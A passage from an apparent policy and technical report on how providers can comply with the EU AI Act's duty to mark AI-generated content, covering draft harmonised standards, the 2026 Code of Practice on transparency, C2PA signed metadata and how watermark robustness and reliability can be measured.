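On a page updated after the standard came out, the software company Lumenova AI (2025) noted that the Commission had not yet cited the standard, so it did not yet give a presumption of conformity. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as in force from 14 October 2026, but this does not show that the Commission has cited it.

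Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity reached the enquiry stage in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026; CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The table lists the latest known stage of the main documents.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry, May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
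| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft, November 2026 | VDE |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry until 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026 | CEN |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 | ETUC |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

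In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The European Parliament and Council instead chose fixed dates. They set the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and emotion recognition. For AI in products such as medical devices, they set it at 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

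Those dates may still leave little time for the transparency standard. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its approval on 12 July. If prEN 18229-2 entered enquiry in early December 2026 and took as long, CEN and CENELEC would approve it in mid-August 2027. The Commission would then have less than four months to cite it before Article 13 applied to the shop's cameras, and the maker would have even less time to use it. A positive first enquiry could make approval considerably faster.

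### What a marking or labelling standard could reuse

Little of the transparency draft is likely to apply directly to marking generated content. Article 13 concerns information about a system, whereas Article 50(2) requires a signal in or attached to each piece of content. The contents of ISO/IEC 12792 include no clause on such marking. An advertising agency could learn from good instructions that its pictures carry a watermark, which detector reads it and which kinds of editing might destroy it, but the instructions could not make the watermark survive that editing.

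EN 18286 may be more useful because its enquiry draft treats quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, which would include Article 50(2). The final version is primarily for high-risk systems, but a company with an image generator could voluntarily adapt the standard's procedures. For example, it could retest its watermark after every model update, check marks supplied by an outside model developer, and record what it does when users report that a mark has disappeared. An authority would still need to test the marks themselves.

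A marking standard could also draw on ISO/IEC 4213, an international standard on measuring the performance of AI classification, which Portail Qualité lists as in preparation. A detector classifies content as marked or unmarked, so ISO/IEC 4213 could supply common ways to calculate its error rates. The marking standard would still need to specify which images to test, how to crop or compress them first, and how many errors are acceptable.

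The main obstacle for labelling is that JTC 21 is writing its transparency standard primarily for suppliers of AI systems. Deployers, such as the advertising agency, must label deepfakes, but many have never designed an AI system or written instructions for one. They need to know where to put a label, how long to keep it on screen and whether people notice it, and a standard on instructions for use is unlikely to tell them.

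## The Code of Practice as an interim specification

Because there is no cited standard for marking, the Code is the most detailed official account of how to comply with Article 50(2). It has one section for providers and another for deployers. Providers that sign commit to putting two kinds of mark on most content, offering a free detector, and testing both the marks and the detector. The Code does not set a minimum score for passing those tests.

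### Six experts and seven months

The AI Office called for participants on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*, and work began on 5 November. Liebermann (2025), in *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice On Transparency*, gave the schedule as one draft in December, another around March and a final text in May or June. The drafters kept to this schedule and finished in June 2026, within eight months of starting, while the quality management standard, EN 18286, took more than three years.

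Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the text. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on providers, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann chaired the group on deployers, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, puts the number of participants at "over 187". This may be a mistake, because Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 187 as the number of written submissions to a public consultation and mentions hundreds of participants.

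Companies, academics, civil society groups and member states commented on the drafts, and the six experts decided what to change. National bodies did not vote on the Code, as they do on a European standard. The experts wrote that consensus might not be possible on every point and that they had tried to balance conflicting views. They also admitted in December that there had been "insufficient time" to work out detailed proposals on every issue.

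### What changed between the drafts

| Measure for providers | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting or logging of output | Mandatory where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Record of each step in the content's history | Mandatory where technically possible | Optional | Optional |
| Marks built into open-weight models, which anyone can download | Mandatory | No such measure | No such measure |
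| Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI without needing a mark | Mandatory for model developers | Optional | Optional |
| Signed certificate of origin for plain text | Mandatory | Encouraged | No such measure |
| Extra watermark that anyone can read, pointing to the right detector | No such measure | Mandatory for audio, images and video | One of several options |
| Suggested measures of accuracy | False positive and false negative rates | The same, plus the success rate of attacks | "Error rate" |

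Most of the loosening of the Code came with the second draft in March 2026. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained that they had made elements voluntary if they went beyond the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) also mentioned flexibility and a lighter compliance burden.

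The legal reason is convincing for open-weight models, since Article 50(2) binds the providers of systems, not the developers of models. There was also a technical problem. Bontcheva and colleagues had already noted in the first draft that the security of such a mark is inherently limited, because anyone who downloads the model also receives, at least implicitly, the key to its watermark. Still, without that measure, someone who runs a downloaded model at home may produce pictures with no mark.

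WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, wanted the second draft to be stronger on privacy, the provenance chain (the record of a file's history), open-weight models and public reporting. It objected that the measure on signed metadata, unlike those on watermarks and logging, did not address privacy. The final text advises signatories to keep sensitive information out of the metadata they add voluntarily. But it leaves the provenance chain optional, does not restore the measure on open-weight models, and does not oblige providers to publish their test results.

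The June text is stricter in places. Marks should now also survive when someone photographs the screen or prints and scans the picture, and signatories must not sell or promote tools for circumventing marks.

### Two layers of marking, and when one is enough

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Under the central obligation, in Measure 1.1, signatories must mark audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs in at least two ways, as long as no single technique can meet all four requirements of Article 50(2).

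If the company behind the footballers' picture has signed the Code, it must attach digitally signed metadata to the file, recording that the picture is AI-generated or manipulated, with a timestamp if the time is available to the system. It must also embed an imperceptible watermark in the picture in case the metadata is lost. The company can buy either technique from a specialist or rely on the developer of the underlying model.

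Text is harder to mark. An answer on a chatbot's screen is "free-form text", which cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. If the user exports the same answer as a Word document, it needs both a watermark and metadata. Free-form text needs no watermark if it is shorter than 200 tokens (the words or fragments of words that a language model processes). That is roughly 150 words of English, so many emails and social media posts will carry no mark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose 200 as the shortest length at which current techniques achieve a basic level of reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall. They did not define a token, and models divide text differently, so the same paragraph could be above the threshold for one chatbot and below it for another.

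One layer is also enough for some systems built into physical products, such as a car's navigation system, if their output is mainly instructive and technical measures keep that output inside the product. If the single layer is metadata, the robustness requirement does not apply.

A signatory may eventually replace the two layers with another technique, possibly a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that the replacement performs at least as well. The March version required proof based on independently verified benchmarks. The final text refers to recognised benchmarks and, until those exist, accepts documented internal testing that the authorities can review. A provider might argue that this already lets it use a single technique based on its own tests, though the passage begins with "In the future".

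Signatories may also use fingerprinting and logging. For fingerprinting, the provider stores a condensed description of a picture or recording and can later compare it with a suspect file. Logging keeps the output word for word, which suits text. Both can identify content that has lost its marks, but neither is sufficient alone, and both raise privacy problems. A signatory that uses them must therefore limit the records to output and give users control over what it stores and for how long.

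Measure 1.2 concerns the removal of marks. Suppose the advertising agency uploads its picture to a second image generator and asks for a sunnier sky. If the second provider has signed the Code, it must make its best efforts to keep the metadata already in the file. Its terms or documentation must also forbid users to strip metadata intentionally. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. The December draft covered all detectable marks, but the final measure protects only metadata, so it does not require the second provider to preserve the first provider's watermark.

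Two further measures are voluntary. They encourage providers to add details such as the AI system's name to the metadata, and to offer a button that would let the agency put a visible label on its picture.

### The detector, the tests and the paperwork

Providers must offer a free detector for each marking technique. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but may never charge groups such as authorities, journalists or researchers. The result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, and users must be able to download a signed copy. A newspaper checking the footballers' picture could keep this copy as evidence. For free-form text, where watermarks are less reliable, the provider may restrict the detector to verified experts.

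Commitment 3 applies the four qualities in Article 50(2) to the marking solution as a whole. If a website strips the metadata but the detector still finds the watermark, the solution can pass.

- **Effectiveness** means that people can access and understand the detector's results. Bontcheva and colleagues deliberately attached no number to it, and panel studies with users are optional.
- **Reliability** means accurate detection on unaltered content of different lengths, sizes and subjects. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", with no figure for "low".
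- **Robustness** covers ordinary damage, such as cropping, compression, screenshots and paraphrasing, and deliberate attacks, such as copying a mark onto other content. The list of operations is long, but it does not specify how severe they should be.
- **Interoperability** means that people can find marks without knowing which company made the content. Signatories must connect their watermark detectors to a common solution by 2 February 2027.

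The Code's glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, this covers only false positives, so a detector that never found a mark would have an error rate of zero. That is surely unintended, because signatories must also test content that carries their own mark. Earlier drafts explicitly named false negatives, and a standard would have to do so again.

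Signatories must test their marking and detection solutions before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions representative of real use. Until recognised methods emerge, they use their own benchmarks and industry practice. They may bring in independent experts. They must also document how they carry out each measure and must follow up substantiated reports of faults. If the authorities make a reasoned request, signatories must give them their documentation and access to the solutions.

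### What an outsider could check

The table sorts the main mandatory measures by whether somebody outside the company, such as a journalist or a university laboratory, could test them.

| Group | Measure | What a tester could do, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testable today | Signed metadata | Generate a file, verify the signature and read the record |
| Testable today | Watermark on unaltered content | Generate a batch of pictures and submit them to the provider's detector |
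| Testable today | Non-removal of metadata | Have the system edit a marked picture and inspect the result; read the terms of use |
| Testable today | Free, understandable detector | Submit content, see whether the result names the type of mark and download the report |
| Needs a method or threshold | Reliability | Common samples and maximum error rates |
| Needs a method or threshold | Robustness to ordinary damage | The severity of each operation and the share of marks that must survive |
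| Needs a method or threshold | Resistance to attacks | An agreed set of attacks, since each provider now chooses its own |
| Needs a method or threshold | Effectiveness | A way to test users' understanding and a minimum result |
| Needs a method or threshold | Alternative to two layers | A benchmark for "at least the same" performance |
| Needs a method or threshold | Interoperability by February 2027 | A criterion for accepting solutions "comparable" to those listed |
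| Promise of effort | Balance among the four qualities | Signatories "strive" for the best possible balance |
| Promise of effort | Full interoperability later | Signatories cooperate "in good faith" |
| Promise of effort | Staff training | Signatories make "proportionate efforts" |

Today's tests can mostly establish whether a mark exists, but not whether it is good enough. Suppose one provider reports that its detector finds the watermark in 98% of pictures after light compression, and another reports 80% after half of the picture is lost. Both could have followed the Code, and nobody could tell from these figures which watermark is stronger. Even checking whether a watermark exists depends on the provider's own detector, because outsiders usually have no other way to read it.

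### What signing changes

The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, did so the next day. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) called the Code the only EU-wide compliance tool with that status for these duties. The signatures were conditional on the Code being found adequate. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, following the Code would not have had the same legal and supervisory value without that finding.

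A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU, and the European Commission has announced that enforcement will focus on monitoring adherence to it. Reed Smith adds that authorities may treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set a fine.

The Code is voluntary, but it can serve as a benchmark for companies that do not sign it. These companies must show by other means that they comply with Article 50, and the European Commission warns that they may have to carry out a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. They may also face more requests for information. The provider of an image generator that uses only metadata, for instance, would have to explain how its pictures remain detectable after a website strips the metadata.

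Adherence to the Code still carries less legal weight than a presumption of conformity. On its page listing the signatories, the European Commission describes the Code as a "legally certain pathway to guarantee and demonstrate compliance". "Guarantee" is too strong, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An authority could act on its own test results without first rebutting a presumption, as it could with a marking standard.

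Standards and the Code also differ in who can claim their benefits. Under *Article 40* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a provider needs only to conform to a cited standard "or parts thereof" and does not have to sign anything. The Code's supervisory benefits go to signatories, which must accept the whole section that applies to them. A company that followed every provider measure without signing would presumably do well in a gap analysis, but would have no formal claim to supervision focused on the Code. A signatory can withdraw by letter, and then loses the benefits.

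In daily supervision, adherence to the Code may at first differ little from a presumption of conformity. An authority that concentrates on adherence will check whether the provider marked its content, ran its tests and kept records. As long as the provider designs those tests itself, its marking solution can pass them and still fail in public use.

### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission counted 266. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the video-avatar company Synthesia. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) presented Meta's signature as a continuation of the labelling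 approach it announced in February 2024. Meta had also launched a research demo of a detector for images made with its own AI.

The list of provider signatories does not include Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Several of these companies are best known for generating pictures or voices, the kinds of content most likely to pass for real. They may still mark their content. Adobe, for example, helped found the coalition behind C2PA, an industry specification for signed metadata. But the authorities will have to examine each company's solutions individually.

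The number of signatories, 103, is a poor measure of how much content the Code covers. Lufthansa, the Barcelona Provincial Council and OpenAI each count as one signatory, and model developers and sellers of marking tools can sign too. A few of the largest signatories probably generate far more content than all the others combined.

### Whether the Code should become the template for a standard

The Code already works as a specification for signed metadata. IPTC, which develops metadata standards for the news media, reviewed each measure and concluded that only C2PA meets the criteria for signed metadata, although the Code does not name it (IPTC). A standards committee that chose a different format would have to persuade companies to replace what they had just built.

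Supervision is likely to have the same effect. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expected the Code to become authorities' main reference point for assessing compliance. Authorities will therefore gain experience with its categories, and companies will organise their records around them. The European Commission also planned two task forces of signatories, starting in September 2026, to share good practice and advance the state of the art. A standards committee could use their results.

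One argument against copying the Code is that its contents changed quickly. The extra public watermark was absent in December, mandatory in March and one option among several in June. Such reversals are normal in drafting, but they suggest that the experts had not settled the technical question by the deadline. Other changes were based on a view of the AI Act's legal scope, and a standards committee has no reason to treat those as technical findings. A committee that wanted a detailed record of a picture's history could include it as an optional part of the standard.

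As Garina pointed out, a more basic problem is that the Code sets out how to comply before common evaluation standards exist. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this, and evidently did not regard their own text as a substitute for such standards. They call for better metadata standards and new watermarking standards, and they commit signatories to adopt interoperability standards as these emerge.

A committee could copy the Code almost word for word and still have no test for robustness. It could reasonably adopt the two layers, the list of operations and the duty to test in realistic conditions, but it would have to supply the samples, severities and error limits itself. It should also review the 200-token threshold, which the drafters expect to become outdated. The speed of drafting is a weaker objection to the Code. JTC 21 worked slowly on its quality management standard, and the draft still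 failed its enquiry vote. A marking standard that took as long might describe watermarks that nobody uses any more.

Some of those numbers may be available before any standard is. The Code lets signatories use internal benchmarks only until recognised ones emerge, in particular those the AI Office has endorsed after consulting the AI Board and the task force. If the AI Office endorsed a robustness test in 2027, provider signatories would have to adopt it, and no standardisation request or vote of national standards bodies would be needed. An authority could then use it to compare different providers' watermarks.

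## Signed metadata and the standards for recording where content came from

The Code requires digitally signed metadata as one of its two layers of marking but does not name a format. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose specification is also called C2PA. The signed records are known publicly as Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) issued version 2.3 of the specification in January, and version 2.4 has since followed.

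### How a generator signs one picture

Suppose the chatbot has just generated the picture of the two footballers. The provider's software then builds a record, which C2PA calls a manifest:

1. It writes assertions, which are individual statements about the picture. One assertion lists the actions that produced it. Here there is a single action, "created", with a source-type code meaning that an AI system generated the picture.
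2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes completely if even one byte of the file changes. The string goes into another assertion, the hard binding, which ties the record to this exact file. The calculation skips the space reserved for the record itself.
3. It writes the claim, which lists the assertions and gives a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with the provider's private key. A certificate in the record identifies the signer and contains the public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If possible, the software also obtains a time-stamp from an independent authority.
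5. It embeds the finished record in the file.

If somebody later changes the source type from AI to camera, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they correct that hash too, the claim no longer matches the signature. They could sign the altered claim with their own key, but the certificate would then identify a different signer. All seven signature algorithms that version 2.3 allows predate the post-quantum standards, which C2PA lists for future support.

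The provider must embed its watermark before computing the hash, because adding it later would change the pixels and break the binding. A picture agency that adds a caption to the file after signing can also break the binding, unless the signer left the caption field out of the hash.

Version 2.3 also added a way to store a record in plain text as a run of invisible characters. The Code, published five months later, still treats text on a chatbot's screen as unable to carry metadata. That is probably sensible, because any program that cleans up pasted text could delete the characters.

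### What a validator reports

A validator is software that checks such a record. Under version 2.3, a record is "well-formed" if it follows the format. A well-formed record is "valid" if the signature is correct, the provider signed while its certificate was in force, and the issuer has not revoked the certificate. A valid record is "trusted" if the certificate leads back through its issuers to one on a trust list. Validators must include C2PA's own list and may add others. The validator also recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the record.

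| What happens to the picture | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes it | A trusted record and a matching hash |
| Someone crops it in a program that ignores C2PA but keeps the metadata | A hash mismatch |
| A website compresses it and keeps the metadata | The same mismatch, even if the picture looks identical |
| The agency crops it in a program that supports C2PA | A new valid record, with the old one attached |
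| Someone changes the source type in the record | An assertion that no longer matches the claim |
| The certificate expires and the record has no time-stamp | A signature outside its period of validity |
| A platform strips the metadata | No record |

C2PA notes that when a file's hash does not match the recorded one, the validator cannot determine whether someone changed the file or the software found the wrong record. The hash also cannot distinguish a swapped face from routine compression.

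This is a problem for marking, because C2PA advises software not to display information from a file that fails the hash check, and requires a warning if the software displays it anyway. After a website compresses the footballers' picture, the file may still contain a correctly signed statement that AI generated the picture, but an app that follows this advice would not show that statement.

If the agency uses a program that supports C2PA, the program signs a new record for the cropped picture. The new file usually does not contain the original picture, so the validator cannot compare the old record with that picture and has to rely on the check that the program made when it opened the original file.

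A missing record proves nothing about where a picture came from. The validator may still find a record elsewhere, for example through a web link in the file's ordinary metadata, but many pictures never had one. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials.

### Tracing a picture back to a lost record

A provider can prepare for the loss of metadata by keeping a copy of each record in an online repository. A watermark in the picture can carry an identifier that points to the record, or a service can compute a fingerprint of the picture and search for a match among the fingerprints it has stored. C2PA calls both methods soft bindings. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that C2PA's list of soft bindings had 53 entries in September 2026, 44 for watermarks and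 nine for fingerprints.

They tested openly available methods of both kinds on the same altered copies. At least one of the two methods worked on 69% of the image copies, and neither worked on the rest. Proprietary methods, which they did not test, might do better.

A false match is arguably worse than no match, because it attaches somebody else's record to the picture. False matches become more likely as the registry grows. If a service stores ten million fingerprints and wrongly matches one pair in ten million, searching for a picture that is not in the registry will return about one false match on average. At that error rate, the best fingerprinting method with a permissive licence recognised 65% of altered images.

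Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprinting. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested the ISCC, the only open fingerprint standard on C2PA's list, and found that adding a watermark changed the fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched. A provider that uses both methods should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

A recovered record won't match the hash of an altered copy. It can show that the copy comes from a picture the chatbot generated, but not what anyone did to it afterwards. That is still useful for Article 50(2), which requires the provider to make the artificial origin detectable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that metadata and watermarks are most useful when the watermark leads back to the fuller record, and less useful when both repeat the same statement.

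### What a conformance test can establish

C2PA runs a conformance programme for products that create or read Content Credentials. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the programme is meant to make these products behave consistently, and a public website lists the conforming ones. The programme also affects which signers validators trust. According to IPTC (2025), C2PA planned to freeze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026 and urged companies to move to the programme and the official list. Older certificates stay valid until they expire.

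For a single signed picture, a laboratory can check whether the record follows the format, the signature is correct, the hash matches the file and the certificate leads to a trust list. Each check has a definite answer, so a standard for signed metadata would not need agreed error rates, as a watermark test does. The laboratory can also change one byte and see whether the validator detects the change.

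Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification defines "valid" and "trusted" as separate grades, so a correct signature from an unlisted signer should count as valid. But another passage requires the validator to reject the claim if the certificate does not lead to a trust list. The open-source validator in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2* treats the two grades as separate. A formal standard would have to settle which rule applies, or two conforming validators could produce different results for the same file.

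None of these checks shows that the signed statement is true, and C2PA does not claim that they do. A dishonest company with an accepted certificate could sign a generated picture as a photograph, and the file would pass the checks. A validator also cannot detect edits that nobody recorded.

A laboratory that tests a provider's own system can avoid part of this problem because it already knows that the pictures are AI-generated. It can ask the chatbot for a thousand pictures and count how many have records that identify them as AI-generated. That would test the marking duty fairly directly, but it would not help a newspaper that receives a picture of unknown origin with a signed statement that it came from a camera.

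### How much signed metadata survives online

Good figures on how often provenance metadata survives uploading are scarce, because most audits of social media count labels. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and they commonly stripped those signals after the upload.

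The online publication Indicator had obtained mostly lower figures from a different set of platforms. In its first audit, in October 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of 516 AI-generated posts, or 33%. In the second, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

These percentages don't measure how often the record survives, because a platform can read the record during the upload, add a label and then delete the record. It can also keep the record and show nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

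Some labels were missing because companies wrote and read the information in different ways. IPTC maintains a vocabulary of source types, with codes for content from cameras, AI systems and other sources. In its analysis of the March audit, IPTC explained that Meta AI wrote the code into ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA record. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA records. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the code in both places.

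IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a crawler that samples images from news sites and other websites. By 1 July 2026, the crawler had analysed 6,845 images and found a C2PA record in 15 (0.22%), four of which were on IPTC's own site. Thirteen of the records were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to a file that had changed after signing.

The crawl does not show whether the other images lost a record or never had one, and 15 records are too few to estimate how often publishing breaks them. The count also predates the marking duty. A simple, direct test would be to upload a thousand signed pictures to each platform, download them, and count how many have an intact record, a hash mismatch or no record. A provider could do little about a bad result by improving its signatures, because the platform controls what happens after the upload.

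### Formal standards for the same records

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage by December 2026 | Relationship to C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 22144 | Content Credentials | Draft | Turns C2PA's specification into an ISO standard |
| ISO/IEC 21617-1 (JPEG Trust) | Framework for trust in media | Published in January 2025; vote on a revised draft closed on 30 December 2025 | Covers many of the same functions |
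| ISO/IEC 26080-1 (MPEG) | Vocabulary for media authenticity | Under development since 13 February 2026 | Not yet clear |
| IPTC source types | Codes for how content originated | In use | Supplies codes for C2PA records |

ISO 22144 has moved slowly. ISO listed it in January 2025 as a draft international standard open to enquiry. In July 2026, DIN's *Authenticity of information* still showed it as a draft, with the planned number of a committee draft, an earlier stage. The project may have gone back a step after the vote, or DIN's entry may be out of date.

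ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records that this association of information scientists considered the draft's technical details fine but voted "No" and asked for a check of the versions of other standards cited in the draft. A bigger difficulty is that C2PA has released versions 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 since the enquiry began, so the ISO standard could be out of date when it appears. A related draft, ISO 32008, builds on ISO 22144 and extends Content Credentials for PDF files. Its comment period closed in August 2025, according to ISO.

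JPEG Trust is further along. ISO (2025) has published the core part of the standard and offers it free of charge, but already lists it for revision. The revised draft has clauses on hashes, signatures and time-stamps, and an annex on its relationship with Content Credentials (ISO). The two technologies also share foundations, as C2PA (2025) prefers existing standards to new ones and stores its records in a container format from the JPEG family.

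The main addition in JPEG Trust is the trust profile, which lets an organisation set its own conditions for accepting a picture. A news agency might require a camera's signature, for example, while an advertising agency might accept generated pictures that are labelled as such. C2PA's "trusted" grade concerns only the signer, so a file could receive that grade and still fail the news agency's profile. Practical experience with JPEG Trust still seems limited, as JPEG (2026) scheduled a walk through "a first deployment" for its November 2026 summit.

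MPEG, which develops video and audio standards, has only begun its "Authenticity for Media" project. DIN's *Information technology* lists the project's first part as a vocabulary. MPEG and JPEG belong to the same ISO/IEC subcommittee, which should make it easier for them to agree on terms. If MPEG goes on to define signatures for video, its work will overlap with C2PA, which added support for live video in version 2.3.

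IPTC's vocabulary complements the other standards, but a file can use it in two places, and the two entries can conflict. Suppose the signed record labels the footballers' picture as AI-generated, while the ordinary metadata lists a camera as its source. If the signer left the ordinary metadata out of the hash, anyone could have changed that field without causing a mismatch. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA for protecting only the parts of a file that the signer includes. C2PA tells signers to include ordinary metadata where possible, and validators can report extra exclusions. A marking standard should also specify that the signed statement prevails over conflicting ordinary metadata.

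None of these documents is a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC could adopt a published ISO standard as a European one, as they did with ISO/IEC 12792, but only one of the three ISO projects, JPEG Trust, has been published.

### Whether only C2PA fits the Code

IPTC based its conclusion on the Code's requirement that signatories sign and time-stamp the metadata in a "secure and tamper-evident manner". IPTC's own source-type field does not meet this requirement when stored in ordinary metadata, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) classes as non-secure because it is unsigned and anyone can edit it. But C2PA has at least one rival. *AI Watermarking* (2026) names SEAL, a less prominent technology that also protects provenance metadata cryptographically. A provider could plausibly use SEAL to sign a statement that a picture is AI-generated. JPEG Trust also provides for signatures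 and time-stamps, but it is too closely related to C2PA to be a fully independent alternative.

The Code therefore allows formats other than C2PA, but the market comes close to supporting only C2PA. OpenAI and Google already use it, and several platforms read it. A SEAL signature might satisfy an authority, yet LinkedIn might not detect it. The Code's rule against removing metadata would also not protect a private format, because it covers only markings that other providers can recognise through open standards.

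Using C2PA does not guarantee compliance either. The specification recommends a time-stamp from an independent authority but does not require one. The signer may instead record a time from its own clock, and the Code leaves open whether that is enough. Since version 2.3, a provider may also put the statement that AI generated the picture among its "gathered" assertions. The signature protects gathered assertions from tampering, but under C2PA's rules the signer does not vouch for them. To close these gaps, a European standard based on C2PA would need to require an independent time-stamp and make the provider vouch for the statement that its content is AI-generated.

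## Watermarks and how to test whether they are robust and reliable

A watermark can survive the cropping and compression that break a signed record, but it is harder to test. A signature is either valid or invalid, whereas a watermark detector calculates a score and reports a mark if the score is above a threshold. The detector will therefore sometimes miss a mark or report one that isn't there. A test standard has to specify how often each error may happen, on what content and after what damage.

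### The four qualities as quantities

In point 79 of its Guidelines, the European Commission defines the four qualities listed in Article 50(2). The right-hand column of the table shows how to measure them, using an approach similar to the one *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) proposes for text.

| Quality | The Commission's definition, shortened | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
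| Effectiveness | The solution detects the provider's marks and enables people to distinguish its AI content from other content | Share of all the system's output that the detector identifies in normal use |
| Reliability | It makes this distinction accurately in nominal conditions, across the variety of content the system produces | True positive rate on unaltered content at a fixed false positive rate, by content type and length |
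| Robustness | It makes this distinction accurately under varying conditions, including common alterations and attacks | True positive rate after each named alteration, at the same threshold |
| Interoperability | Different providers' solutions work together, whichever marking techniques they use | No single error rate, because it depends on shared formats and detectors |

Suppose the company behind the footballers' picture tests its detector on 1,000 marked pictures and 1,000 ordinary photographs. The detector finds the mark in 980 of the marked pictures, a true positive rate of 98%, and wrongly reports a mark in 10 of the photographs, a false positive rate of 1%. If the company lowers the threshold, the detector will find more of the marked pictures but also wrongly report more photographs. A true positive rate means little by itself, since a detector that reported a mark in every file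 would score 100%.

Effectiveness covers failures that the other two measurements miss. If a software fault leaves one picture in ten unmarked, a detector with a true positive rate of 98% will identify only 88% of the system's output.

The law firm PLMJ notes that the Code uses the same metrics for robustness and reliability, so a laboratory can test both by running the detector on a set of files, altering the files and running it again. The laboratory must keep the detector's threshold the same in both runs, because a user who checks a file rarely knows what has happened to it.

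### How a keyed text watermark works

Text is the hardest case because it has no pixels in which to hide a signal. The watermark has to be in the choice of words. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot. Delbianco and colleagues analyse a simplified version that adds one step to the way a language model chooses each token:

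1. The software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the model's vocabulary a value of 0 or 1. Without the key, these values look random.
3. The software draws two candidates for the next token, using the model's normal probabilities.
4. It keeps the candidate with the higher value, or picks one at random if the values are equal.

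A detector with the key can recalculate the values from the text alone, without running the language model. About half the tokens in unmarked text have the value 1, and the share is higher in marked text.

How much higher depends on how predictable the text is. Let C be the collision probability, which is the chance that the two candidates are the same token. If they are the same, the software has no choice to make, and the token has the value 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them has the value 1 three-quarters of the time. The expected share of 1s is therefore C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4, which equals 1/2 + (1 − C)/4. The second term is the bias that the detector looks for:

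ε = (1 − C)/4

If the next token is almost certain, as in a famous quotation, C is close to 1 and the bias almost disappears. Dathathri and colleagues name text length and this predictability as the two main influences on detection.

Editing weakens the bias further. Each value depends on the token itself and on the h tokens before it that form the seed. If someone replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, a value keeps its bias only if all h + 1 tokens are unchanged. The share of the signal that survives is:

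ρ = (1 − δ)^(h+1)

With four seed tokens, replacing one token in ten leaves 0.9^5, or 59%, of the signal.

### A worked example against the 200-token threshold

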